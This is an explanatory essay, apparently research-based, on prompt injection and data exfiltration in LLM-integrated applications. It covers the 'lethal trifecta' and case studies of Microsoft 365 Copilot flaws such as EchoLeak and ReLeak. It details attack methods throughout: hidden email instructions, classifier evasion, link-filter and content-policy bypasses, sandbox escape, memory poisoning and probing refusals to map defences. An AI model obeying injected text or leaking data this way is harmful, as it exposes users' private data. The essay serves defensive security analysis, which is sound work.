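# Security of applications built on large language models: why developers and end users both need threat models

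## How an application built on a language model can be made to leak data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. An LLM-integrated application sends text to such a model and uses the output to inform someone or to take an action. The first popular chatbots mostly provided information, but developers have since connected models to mailboxes, document stores, code repositories and web browsers, where a few words of output can send a message or change a file. Anyone who can get text into the model's input, including an outsider without an account or password, then has some influence over what the application does, so private data can leak without anyone breaking in.

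### One message, from inbox to outgoing request

Suppose a user has connected an assistant that summarises email to their mailbox with an OAuth grant, which lets one service act on a user's account at another without the user sharing a password. The developer has given the model tools, which are functions it can call. One searches and reads mail, and another sends it. This assistant is an agent, meaning an application in which the model chooses and runs actions through tools.

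A user asks an email assistant to summarize their unread mail. The application fetches the messages and combines them into a single prompt, with the developer's instructions first, then the user's request, then the messages. One message, from a stranger, includes a few lines telling the assistant to find a password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. The application sends the prompt to the model, which outputs a call to the search tool. The application runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to the sending tool, with the reset email as the content and the stranger's address as the recipient. The application runs that call too, under the user's own permissions. The model then writes the summary, and the user reads it, unaware that the reset email was forwarded.

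In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives nearly the same example. He adds that models vary between runs, so the same message may work once and fail the next time. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions.

The stranger's email is untrusted content, meaning text or images that reach the model and that someone other than its user or developer could have written. The attack is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in the content it reads as if the user or developer had given them. It is called indirect prompt injection when, as here, the attacker never talks to the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider, and an exit channel is any route by which data can leave. The sending tool is an obvious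 exit channel, but Willison points out that a tool that can load an image from the web or show the user a link to click is also one, because a web address can carry stolen text to the server that receives the request.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For the mail assistant, that includes any email that anyone sends the user. A threat model is a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what will be done about it. The user in the story made no mistake and asked only for what the product offers. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no mistake or special action by the victim. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a zero-click attack that could steal data through an unread email.

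Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the users themselves push a model past its rules, for instance to get a recipe for a weapon. The user is the attacker and the company behind the model is embarrassed, whereas in the mail example the user is the victim. Willison thinks confusing the two is harmful because developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking conclude that it is the model company's problem and ignore it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes the two less sharply and allows that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. The techniques do overlap, but Willison's division is more useful for deciding who needs protection from whom.

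### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was supposed to translate a sentence but instead carried out the instruction inside it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. Applications use SQL to query databases, and a careless developer builds a query by adding a visitor's input directly to a fixed string. An attacker can then type input that closes off the expected value and starts a new command, which the database runs. Developers were building GPT-3 prompts the same way, by adding a user's text to a fixed instruction.

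Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the developer's command and the visitor's value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command. Willison wanted a language model that separated instructions from input in the same way. One OpenAI model already accepted them as separate fields, but injections placed in the input still worked. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that a parameterised version looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

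In these early cases the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect version in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models with tools to search the web, open addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing touched a real system. In one demonstration, an incoming email acted as a computer worm written in plain English. It caused the assistant to read the address book and forward the email to the contacts in it, where other people's assistants could pick it up. In another, the injected text was an instruction to get the user's real name, which the model could then leak through a search query or a link. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers.

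That second attack also worked on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. The injected text stated only the aim, and the model came up with its own small talk to achieve it, asking again later if the user had not answered. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them got through when they were placed in a web page. These demonstrations, on models from early 2023, show that a stranger's text can cause an application to leak a victim's data, but they do not measure how often this happens. The team's attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs.

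*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this route for leaking data stays open. In SQL injection and several other classic attacks, a system mistakes data for instructions, even though it handles the two differently. A database, for example, executes commands but stores or compares values. Engineers can therefore enforce the distinction, and parameterised queries do this for SQL, which addresses the root cause of the attack.

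A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a small unit of text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The model receives the developer's instruction and the candidate's line as one sequence. Engineers can make the attack less likely to succeed by training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking the CV as data, or adding a detector for suspicious text. In David C's view, all these measures try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and filters for known phrases are the weakest because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

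David C concludes that designers have been using the wrong analogy and should think instead of a confused deputy, a program with privileges that an attacker induces to use them for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they should assume that it will sometimes go wrong and limit the damage. Once the model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. David C therefore emphasises deterministic safeguards most, ordinary code that allows or refuses an action by a fixed rule, whatever the model produces. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while the model is processing text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule the mail assistant could not search the mailbox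 or send anything while a stranger's email was in the prompt. It could still summarise the email, but could not answer it with details from older ones. CaMeL, a design that limits what injected text can do, is meant to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The argument that prompt injection has no complete fix because models only predict next tokens is based on their architecture and is not a proof. David C himself writes of a "good chance" that no proper fix will come. A model can learn to treat an email differently from an order even if its architecture doesn't force it to, and recent models have become considerably better at this. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a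 running log on his blog. The test used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. They were run against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode where software rather than the user approves actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is a striking change from 2023. But even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the uncertainty is wider than that because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. Willison, who says he would love to believe the problem is solved, asked for independent confirmation and described an attack he could not see the system stopping. In that attack, a software package's documentation includes a routine-looking setup step that runs a second, malicious package.

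The risk from a small remaining success rate depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 300 emails has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is why Willison calls 99 per cent a failing grade in application security, and why he distrusts products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks. David C's advice on limiting damage still applies despite the better test results, as long as the success rate is above zero and an attacker is willing to keep trying.

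### The lethal trifecta

To limit the damage, Willison proposes a test that a non-specialist can apply. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An attacker needs all three elements to steal data. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to get an instruction to the model. Without private data, the model may follow the instruction, but there is nothing worth taking. Without an exit channel, the model might collect the user's passwords but could not send them to the attacker. Unlike a better filter or a better-trained model, removing any one element blocks the theft even when the model falls for the attack completely. This protects only against theft, so an agent without an exit channel can still give its user a false summary or delete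 the wrong files.

The mail assistant has the whole trifecta after a single connection, because a mailbox is private and full of text from strangers, and mail programs can send mail. Other users assemble the combination one tool at a time. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect tools and data sources to a model, lets them combine tools from different suppliers. Each tool may be reasonable on its own, but Willison argues that no vendor can then protect the user from the combination.

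Willison usually recommends blocking the route by which data leaves, because that reduces the application's usefulness the least. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025, and vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking that route. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says the mode does not keep injected instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Willison approves of the mode but notes what it implies about ChatGPT's default settings.

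An application can leak data even when its developer restricts which addresses it can contact. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker could not get the model to put stolen data into an address it made up. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. According to Willison's log, Ayush Paul exploited this in July 2026 with a site that had links for the letters of the alphabet. Each request was permitted, but by following one link after another, the model spelled out the user's name to the site's owner. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. In an earlier case, the customer-management company Salesforce allowed its agent's pages to load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains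 had expired. Researchers registered it and received the data.

### Whether the attack surface is new

SecurityBrief UK reports the NCSC as saying that the confusability of language models creates an attack surface unlike that of traditional software. There is a good case for this. In an ordinary mail program, a stranger's text does nothing until a person reads it. If a language model is connected to the mailbox, the same text becomes input to a decision about what to do with the mailbox. The text contains no malformed characters or executable code for a scanner to catch, and writing it takes little technical skill, as Greshake and colleagues observed.

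Hashemi Natanzi and Tang see less novelty. Their June 2026 survey traces many practical failures to faults that security engineers have known for decades, including weak input validation, excess privilege, confused deputies and poor logging. They do consider the interface new, because natural language can carry the user's wishes, an outsider's evidence, an executable instruction and an attempt at manipulation in the same paragraph.

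The mail assistant is a fairly good example of data theft through flaws that an auditor could have identified before language models existed. It could send mail although its job was to summarise, which is excess privilege. The application did not check the recipient's address, which is weak validation. If it also kept no record of which message the assistant had read before sending the data, nobody could reconstruct the theft afterwards.

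*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models amplify old web weaknesses and add some of their own. The paper matches the ten main LLM risks listed by OWASP, a community project on application security, against a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It groups prompt injection with SQL injection, and misinformation is the only risk with no counterpart. The matching is loose, because the paper counts excessive agency and the leaking of an application's hidden instructions as novel risks, but its table assigns both to existing classes. Classifying risks as old or new also does not settle much, since prompt injection and SQL injection can share a class even though only SQL injection has a fix for its root cause.

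Whether a team regards the problem as new or familiar matters more for what it does in practice. A team that regards it as new will test its application with hostile content, teach its web developers that their instincts may mislead them, and reject some uses altogether. It may also delay action while waiting for a special AI security product. A team that regards the problem as familiar can start at once by cutting permissions and checking tool calls in code. Its typical mistake would be to consider the problem solved after installing a filter, as it rightly would after parameterising a query. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn against both fatalism and optimism about models. Their central recommendation, that untrusted language should never directly authorise an external action, is close to David C's.

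Government advice now takes a similar approach. The joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published on 1 May 2026 by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers both the vulnerabilities of agents and the risks of their own behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists concerns including the old problem of far too broad access and the newer one of agents acting faster than people can review. The NCSC followed with interim advice in August. According to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it tells organisations to threat-model an agent's prompts, tools and networks, not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model, and to include OAuth grants and access keys when assessing the damage a compromised agent could do.

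The evidence so far suggests that attackers get in through a weakness that is new in that nobody can yet fix it the way developers fix SQL injection. Once in, they can take data mostly because of long-known security flaws, which have long-known remedies.

### Four roles and four questions

The mail example assumed an honest developer who would apply the remedies. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. It describes an application that sits between the user and the model. The user does not see the prompt that the application sends, and the company running the model does not see what the user originally asked. A malicious developer, or an intruder who has taken over the application, can therefore alter messages in both directions without either end noticing.

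They tested this on a shopping chatbot with 50 questions from customers comparing two products, where the attacker wanted the answer to favour one of them. Without an attack, human raters found this bias in 2 per cent of answers from GPT-3.5 and in none from GPT-4. When the attacker changed the hidden instructions that set up the chatbot, the figures rose to 97 and 100 per cent. GPT-4 was no safer despite being the stronger model, which makes sense because it is designed to follow the application's instructions. The team proposed digital signatures, so that each end could verify what the other had sent. The experiment measured biased advice, not data theft, but the developer's access makes both possible. A developer who can already read a customer's mailbox can misuse it without prompt injection. Users need to include the developer in their threat model, because the developer's own threat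 model will tend to omit this risk.

Responsibility for an application of this sort falls to four roles, and one company can hold several of them.

| Role | What it controls in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model responds to instructions in the mail it reads |
| Application developer | Which tools exist, what they may do, and which actions need approval |
| Security team of the organisation using the application | Which applications staff may connect, on what permissions, with what monitoring |
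| End user | What to connect, what to ask for, and what to approve |

Product designers most easily overestimate the end user as a safeguard. In an Anthropic study described in Willison's log, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked their permission as it worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Nobody had told them what to watch for, as is also the case in offices. Anthropic calculated that its automatic approval system would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands.

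Hashemi Natanzi and Tang offer eight questions for a review before an application goes into service, covering matters as far apart as human oversight and recovery plans. For the loss of data in particular, four are enough:

1. What private data was reachable?
2. Where did outside text come in?
3. How could data leave?
4. Who could have closed each route?

The mail assistant could read the entire mailbox, and anyone who knew the address could send it text. Data could leave through the sending tool, and perhaps through links or images in the summary. The developer could have left out the sending tool or restricted it to known recipients. If the user worked for a company, its security team could have refused the OAuth grant. The user could have declined to connect the mailbox, but would then have had no assistant. The model provider could have made the attack less likely to work, but did not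 control what the assistant was connected to.

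## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft through an unread email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for organisations that keep their email, documents and chats in Microsoft's cloud. Employees ask it questions about their work, and it answers from the company's data. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can email the people who do. Since January 2025, researchers have reported several ways an outsider's email could make Copilot leak data. Microsoft has fixed all the flaws described below. They are useful for examining who can prevent such leaks, because the developer, the customer's security team and the user are different people.

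### How a stranger's email gets into the prompt

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches for material relevant to the user's question and adds what it finds to the prompt. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, a common interface to an organisation's data, and can fetch material from the user's mailbox, OneDrive, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The model, then OpenAI's GPT-4, receives the question and the retrieved material as one text. Copilot can search an email whether or not the user has opened it.

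The attacker still has to get Copilot to fetch the email, which it does only if the email seems relevant to something the employee asks. Itay Ravia, who heads the group that found EchoLeak, did not know how Copilot ranks material, so he reasoned from the usual method. That method turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of the question. The comparison usually uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is close to 1 for texts on the same subject. A short email about one subject will be close to only a few questions.

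An attacker can improve the odds of retrieval by sending many emails, or one long email that the system splits into passages, each with its own embedding. Ravia's group also looked at adding random characters to a text. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the cosine similarity between a text and its garbled copy fell as low as 0.7, which is less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". A language model would probably still understand the garbled copy, so an attacker could use such copies to spread one instruction across many subjects. The group could not tune this method without knowing which embedding model Copilot used, so it instead used a long email that repeated the instructions under headings on common office matters. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

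The "zero-click" attack therefore still requires the employee to ask Copilot something. The attacker cannot choose when this happens, but asking questions is a normal use of the product.

### The four controls that EchoLeak got past

Aim Security, where Ravia's group then worked, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, after it had been fixed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes it as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Microsoft had protected Copilot with four controls, and the attack had to bypass each of them.

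The earliest defense was a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, which screened content for what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks. It should have kept the email from reaching Copilot's language model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Office emails often tell people to do things, so the classifier had few signs that this one was malicious. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections to train on. He thinks detecting such an email is inherently difficult but not impossible.

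Once the model follows the instructions, the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. Copilot at the time could only reach resources inside the organisation, so the researchers first tried a link in its answer, with the stolen text added to the web address. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites before the user could click them. But Copilot's answers are in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that has several ways of writing a link. The filter caught the common one but missed variants in which the address is written separately from the link's text. It had the same gap for images, which suit an attacker better because a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, without a click.

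Copilot's content security policy also restricted the browser. Such a policy lists, among other things, the places from which the browser may load images for a website. A request to the attacker's server should have failed because the server was not on Copilot's list. But the list had nearly thirty entries, including the domains of whole Microsoft services such as SharePoint, Teams and Bing, and some of these services will fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first found such a function in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar function in Teams required no action from the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. Teams then sent the attacker's server a request with the data in the address, which the policy did not block because it applied only to requests made by the browser.

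Copilot also cites the sources of its answers. Citations come too late to stop a theft, but an employee who saw a stranger's email listed under an answer about parental leave might have reported it. The attacker wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot omitted it from the citations. This control failed because it depended on the same model that the attacker was steering.

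The classifier and the citations relied on how a model behaves. The link filter and the content security policy were fixed rules in ordinary code, the sort of safeguard that David C recommends, but they failed too. The filter did not cover every way of writing a link, and the policy allowed services that forward requests. Finding all such gaps is hard, but once engineers close one, rewording the email will not reopen it.

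### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls the central step of the attack an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source cause the model to use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email contained a request for the most sensitive information in the model's context, which included documents and messages the attacker had no right to see. Ravia compares this to a low-privilege Unix program that accesses protected files through a more privileged one, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

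He accepts that OWASP's category of indirect prompt injection fits EchoLeak best, but he thinks it is too broad to lead to a defence. He compares it to "buffer overflow", which covers a large family of memory errors. He thinks the narrower term "stack overflow" was important to the development of stack canaries, which are known values placed in memory so that a program can detect when an overflow has overwritten them. A defence built around scope violations would look for outside text that makes the model use inside data, and would not need to decide whether an email sounds malicious.

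Checking whether an outsider's text determines which internal data the model uses is more promising than looking for suspicious wording, but attacks are still hard to distinguish from legitimate requests. An employee who asks Copilot to answer a supplier's questions from the company's price list wants the supplier's text to determine which data the model uses. Only the employee's consent distinguishes this from an attack, and the application would have to infer the extent of that consent from a request as vague as "deal with this email". It would also need to know which passage in the prompt led the model to which data, and the model's output doesn't include a record of this.

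In a short post with the same title as Ravia's, Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia calls it new because earlier demonstrations needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could take only very restricted data. Both descriptions seem right, because EchoLeak extracted data in a familiar way but made it much easier to get malicious instructions to the chatbot.

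### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: the instruction is in the link

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the security company Varonis, described three chained flaws in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. They let an attacker give Copilot instructions without planting text in the mailbox. When the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot took text in the address as a prompt and carried it out with the victim's access to email, calendar and files.

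The other two flaws let the data reach the attacker. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the browser requested an image before Copilot's software had made the output safe, and that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, relayed the request to the attacker. Security engineers have long known about both types of fault: a race between two processes, and a server that sends requests of an attacker's choosing. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that the link itself was unlikely to set off a filter because it led to a microsoft.com domain.

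CoSnitch, which Varonis published in August 2026, also began with a link, which ran a prompt of the attacker's choice in the victim's signed-in session as soon as the victim clicked it. It affected the consumer product, Copilot Personal, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. The researchers found it largely by talking to Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Copilot explained each refusal, and that the researchers used the explanations to work out its defences.

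Through CoSnitch, an attacker could reach what the victim had told Copilot in their sessions. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, the attacker could reach those as well. A separate flaw in the chain let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory about the user when Copilot summarised the page. Changing the user's password would not have removed those instructions.

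### ReLeak: three exits from one email

Ravia's group became Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 it published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a sequel to EchoLeak with three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in EchoLeak, an email sat unopened in the inbox until an ordinary request caused Copilot to retrieve it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

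One way to get the data out was again through an image. Copilot put confidential text into the image's address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing's servers passed the request to the attacker. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which needed at least one click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, so a route through Bing was still open some weeks after whatever changes Microsoft had made in response to SearchLeak by mid-June.

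An attacker could also extract data through Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Following the email's instructions, Copilot saved a document containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's servers visited the link when they processed the file in the background, as they do with files stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A content security policy could not have prevented this, because the request did not come from a browser.

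The last exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave it. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. This is the most awkward of the three exits for a customer's security team, because even a careful team that relied on the documentation to list Copilot's exit channels would have ruled it out. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though Antipov found no confirmation that the flaw extended to those agents.

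The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | How the instructions arrived | How data could leave | What the user had to do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Email | Image request relayed by Teams | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Before 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Link to a Microsoft address | Image request relayed by Bing | Click the link | By 15 June 2026 |
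| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 (consumer Copilot) | Link to Copilot's website | Transfer to the attacker's server | Click the link | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox, CVE-2026-78501 | Email | Direct connection from the sandbox | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated file, CVE-2026-124132 | Email | Link visited by Microsoft's file processing | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 11 November 2026 |
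| ReLeak, image, CVE-2026-124115 | Email | Image request relayed by Bing | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 15 November 2026 |

In the email cases, Copilot could leak data without a tool for writing to outsiders, unlike the mail assistant with its sending function. The data always left as a side effect of something harmless, such as showing a picture or saving a file. Willison's advice to block the way out is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because a developer who leaves out the sending tool still has to check each new feature, and each service it calls, for requests that could carry data. Faisal reports Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is a fair criticism of the classifier, but less clearly fair to the engineers who closed the earlier exits while their colleagues added features that opened others.

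The severity scores for these flaws deserve some caution. Faisal and Antipov agree on the three ReLeak numbers and on a score of 8.6 out of 10 for the sandbox flaw, which Antipov says was revised from 7.4. Antipov could not confirm scores for the other two flaws, and Faisal says two of the three catalogue entries were still only reserved when he wrote.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the gap to whether the attack requires user interaction. In the scoring formula, CVSS 3.1, requiring interaction lowers one factor from 0.85 to 0.62. For a remote attack that is easy to carry out, needs no account and only exposes data, this lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5. If the damage also reaches beyond the faulty component, the score drops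 from 8.6 to 7.4, and the sandbox flaw has had both of those scores. Antipov gives no reason for the revision, but it would be consistent with a change of mind about whether asking Copilot a question counts as interaction.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own severity scale despite the middling score, The Next Web reported. Customers would have struggled to judge urgency from these ratings, though they had nothing to install.

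### What was left for the customer

Ravia wrote that, to the best of his group's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. How the attack worked mostly supports this. The classifier, the link filter and the list of image sources were all part of Microsoft's service, so customers could not fix them, and the employee made no mistake that training could have prevented. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames the default configuration, which might suggest that a safer setting existed, but Microsoft would still be responsible for having chosen the default.

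Microsoft also made the repairs. In its advisory on CoSnitch, it tells users that they don't need to do anything and that it published the entry for transparency. 三村 (2026), in *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正*, reported that Microsoft gave customers the same message about 18 flaws in its cloud services that it disclosed on 17 September 2026. One of these, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a score of 9.9.

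When Microsoft repairs a service centrally, every customer gets the fix at once, whereas an ordinary software update protects only those who install it. But customers depend on Microsoft's timetable and usually do not know that there is a flaw to fix. After receiving the reports, Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to repair the ReLeak sandbox flaw, roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to repair the file and image flaws, and about eight months to repair CoSnitch.

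During those weeks, customers could rely only on measures that work without knowledge of the particular flaw. The best of these is to limit what Copilot can reach. Copilot reads with the permissions of the employee who is asking, so an attacker who steers it can get only what that employee can open. If a company has mistakenly shared a folder of salary records with all its staff, an email to any employee who uses Copilot might be enough to steal from the folder. Once the company corrects the sharing, the attacker has to reach someone in payroll, and that person has to ask Copilot a suitable question.

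For this reason, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* recommended reviewing permissions after SearchLeak. It also advised administrators to watch for odd Copilot search links and unusual connections to Bing's image service. Such monitoring could in principle have caught SearchLeak, but it would have been of little use against the ReLeak exit through generated files, because that request went from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without crossing the customer's network.

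Ravia's statement is consistent with the value of narrower permissions, which limit how much an attacker can take but do not prevent the attack. They help least for people such as chief executives and company lawyers, who need access to sensitive material and receive a lot of mail from strangers. A security team could also choose not to give these people Copilot, or to give it to them without access to their mail if the product allows that. Ravia's claim assumes that the company has already decided to use Copilot with everything connected, but that decision is the customer's.

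Users had fewer useful choices. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, their only one was not to use Copilot. SearchLeak required a click, but anyone who checked the link first would have seen a real Microsoft address. CoSnitch is the exception, because users had chosen which accounts to connect, and someone who had connected none stood to lose much less.

So most of the responsibility is Microsoft's. It decided that external email and confidential files could enter the same prompt, it built the channels through which data could leave, and only it could close them. The customer's security team is responsible for how much data Copilot could access.

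### No known victims, and finders with something to sell

Nobody is known to have lost data through any of these flaws. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Microsoft lists CoSnitch as not exploited and describes working attack code for it as unproven. ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation of SearchLeak, and Cato knows of none of ReLeak.

These statements are not equally strong evidence. Cato can report only what it knows about. Microsoft ran the servers that relayed the data, so it was much better placed to search for traces, although it also had an interest in finding none. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because in EchoLeak the browser contacted only Microsoft domains and the answer did not cite the email. The lack of known victims is good evidence against large-scale theft, but weaker evidence against a few careful thefts from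 chosen targets.

The sceptic also points out that the people who found the flaws sell defences. Ravia ends his account of EchoLeak by recommending his company's own guardrails, which he says protect against scope violations in a way that existing public guardrails do not. He also credits the research with "multiple breakthroughs in AI security". His commercial interest is a reason to discount that praise and to be cautious about his claim that customers could do nothing, which comes two paragraphs before he offers a product. There is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, because Microsoft assigned them numbers and changed its service in response.

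Not all the reports come from vendors of defences. Microsoft credits three people for CoSnitch: one works for Varonis, one works for Microsoft, and one is listed without a company. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the researcher's blog Embrace The Red, describes further ways of getting data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version. Microsoft catalogued these as CVE-2026-24299 and has since fixed them.

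Everything on record about the Copilot cases is a demonstration, so they are not evidence that criminals use indirect prompt injection to steal company data. Thieves may well have easier methods, such as a fake login page, that don't require studying how Copilot retrieves email. That could change as AI agents, which attackers can use as well as defenders, reduce the work involved. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws with the help of agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, with people supervising.

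## The GitHub MCP server: a leak created by combining permitted actions

Microsoft decides what Copilot can read and which features could let data out. Many users of other agents make these decisions themselves when they connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In May 2025, researchers used GitHub's MCP server to leak private data without breaking a tool or forging a permission.

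### What an MCP server does and who chooses it

In MCP, a client connects to one or more servers and gives a language model access to the tools they provide. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes the client as the software the user uses directly, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is usually a program that users install on their own computer, though GitHub also runs a remote version of its server.

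When a client connects, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The client adds this list to the model's prompt, and the model uses the descriptions to choose which tools to call. The client passes these calls to the server, which runs them.

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server lets an agent read code, answer bug reports and propose changes. Geoffrey Huntley counted 93 tools in the server in August 2025, according to Willison. The user authorises the agent with an access token, a string that replaces a password and grants a set of permissions.

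The user, or their employer's security team, chooses which MCP servers to connect. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers about a year after MCP appeared. A supplier therefore cannot know which other servers' tools will run alongside its own.

### The demonstration of May 2025

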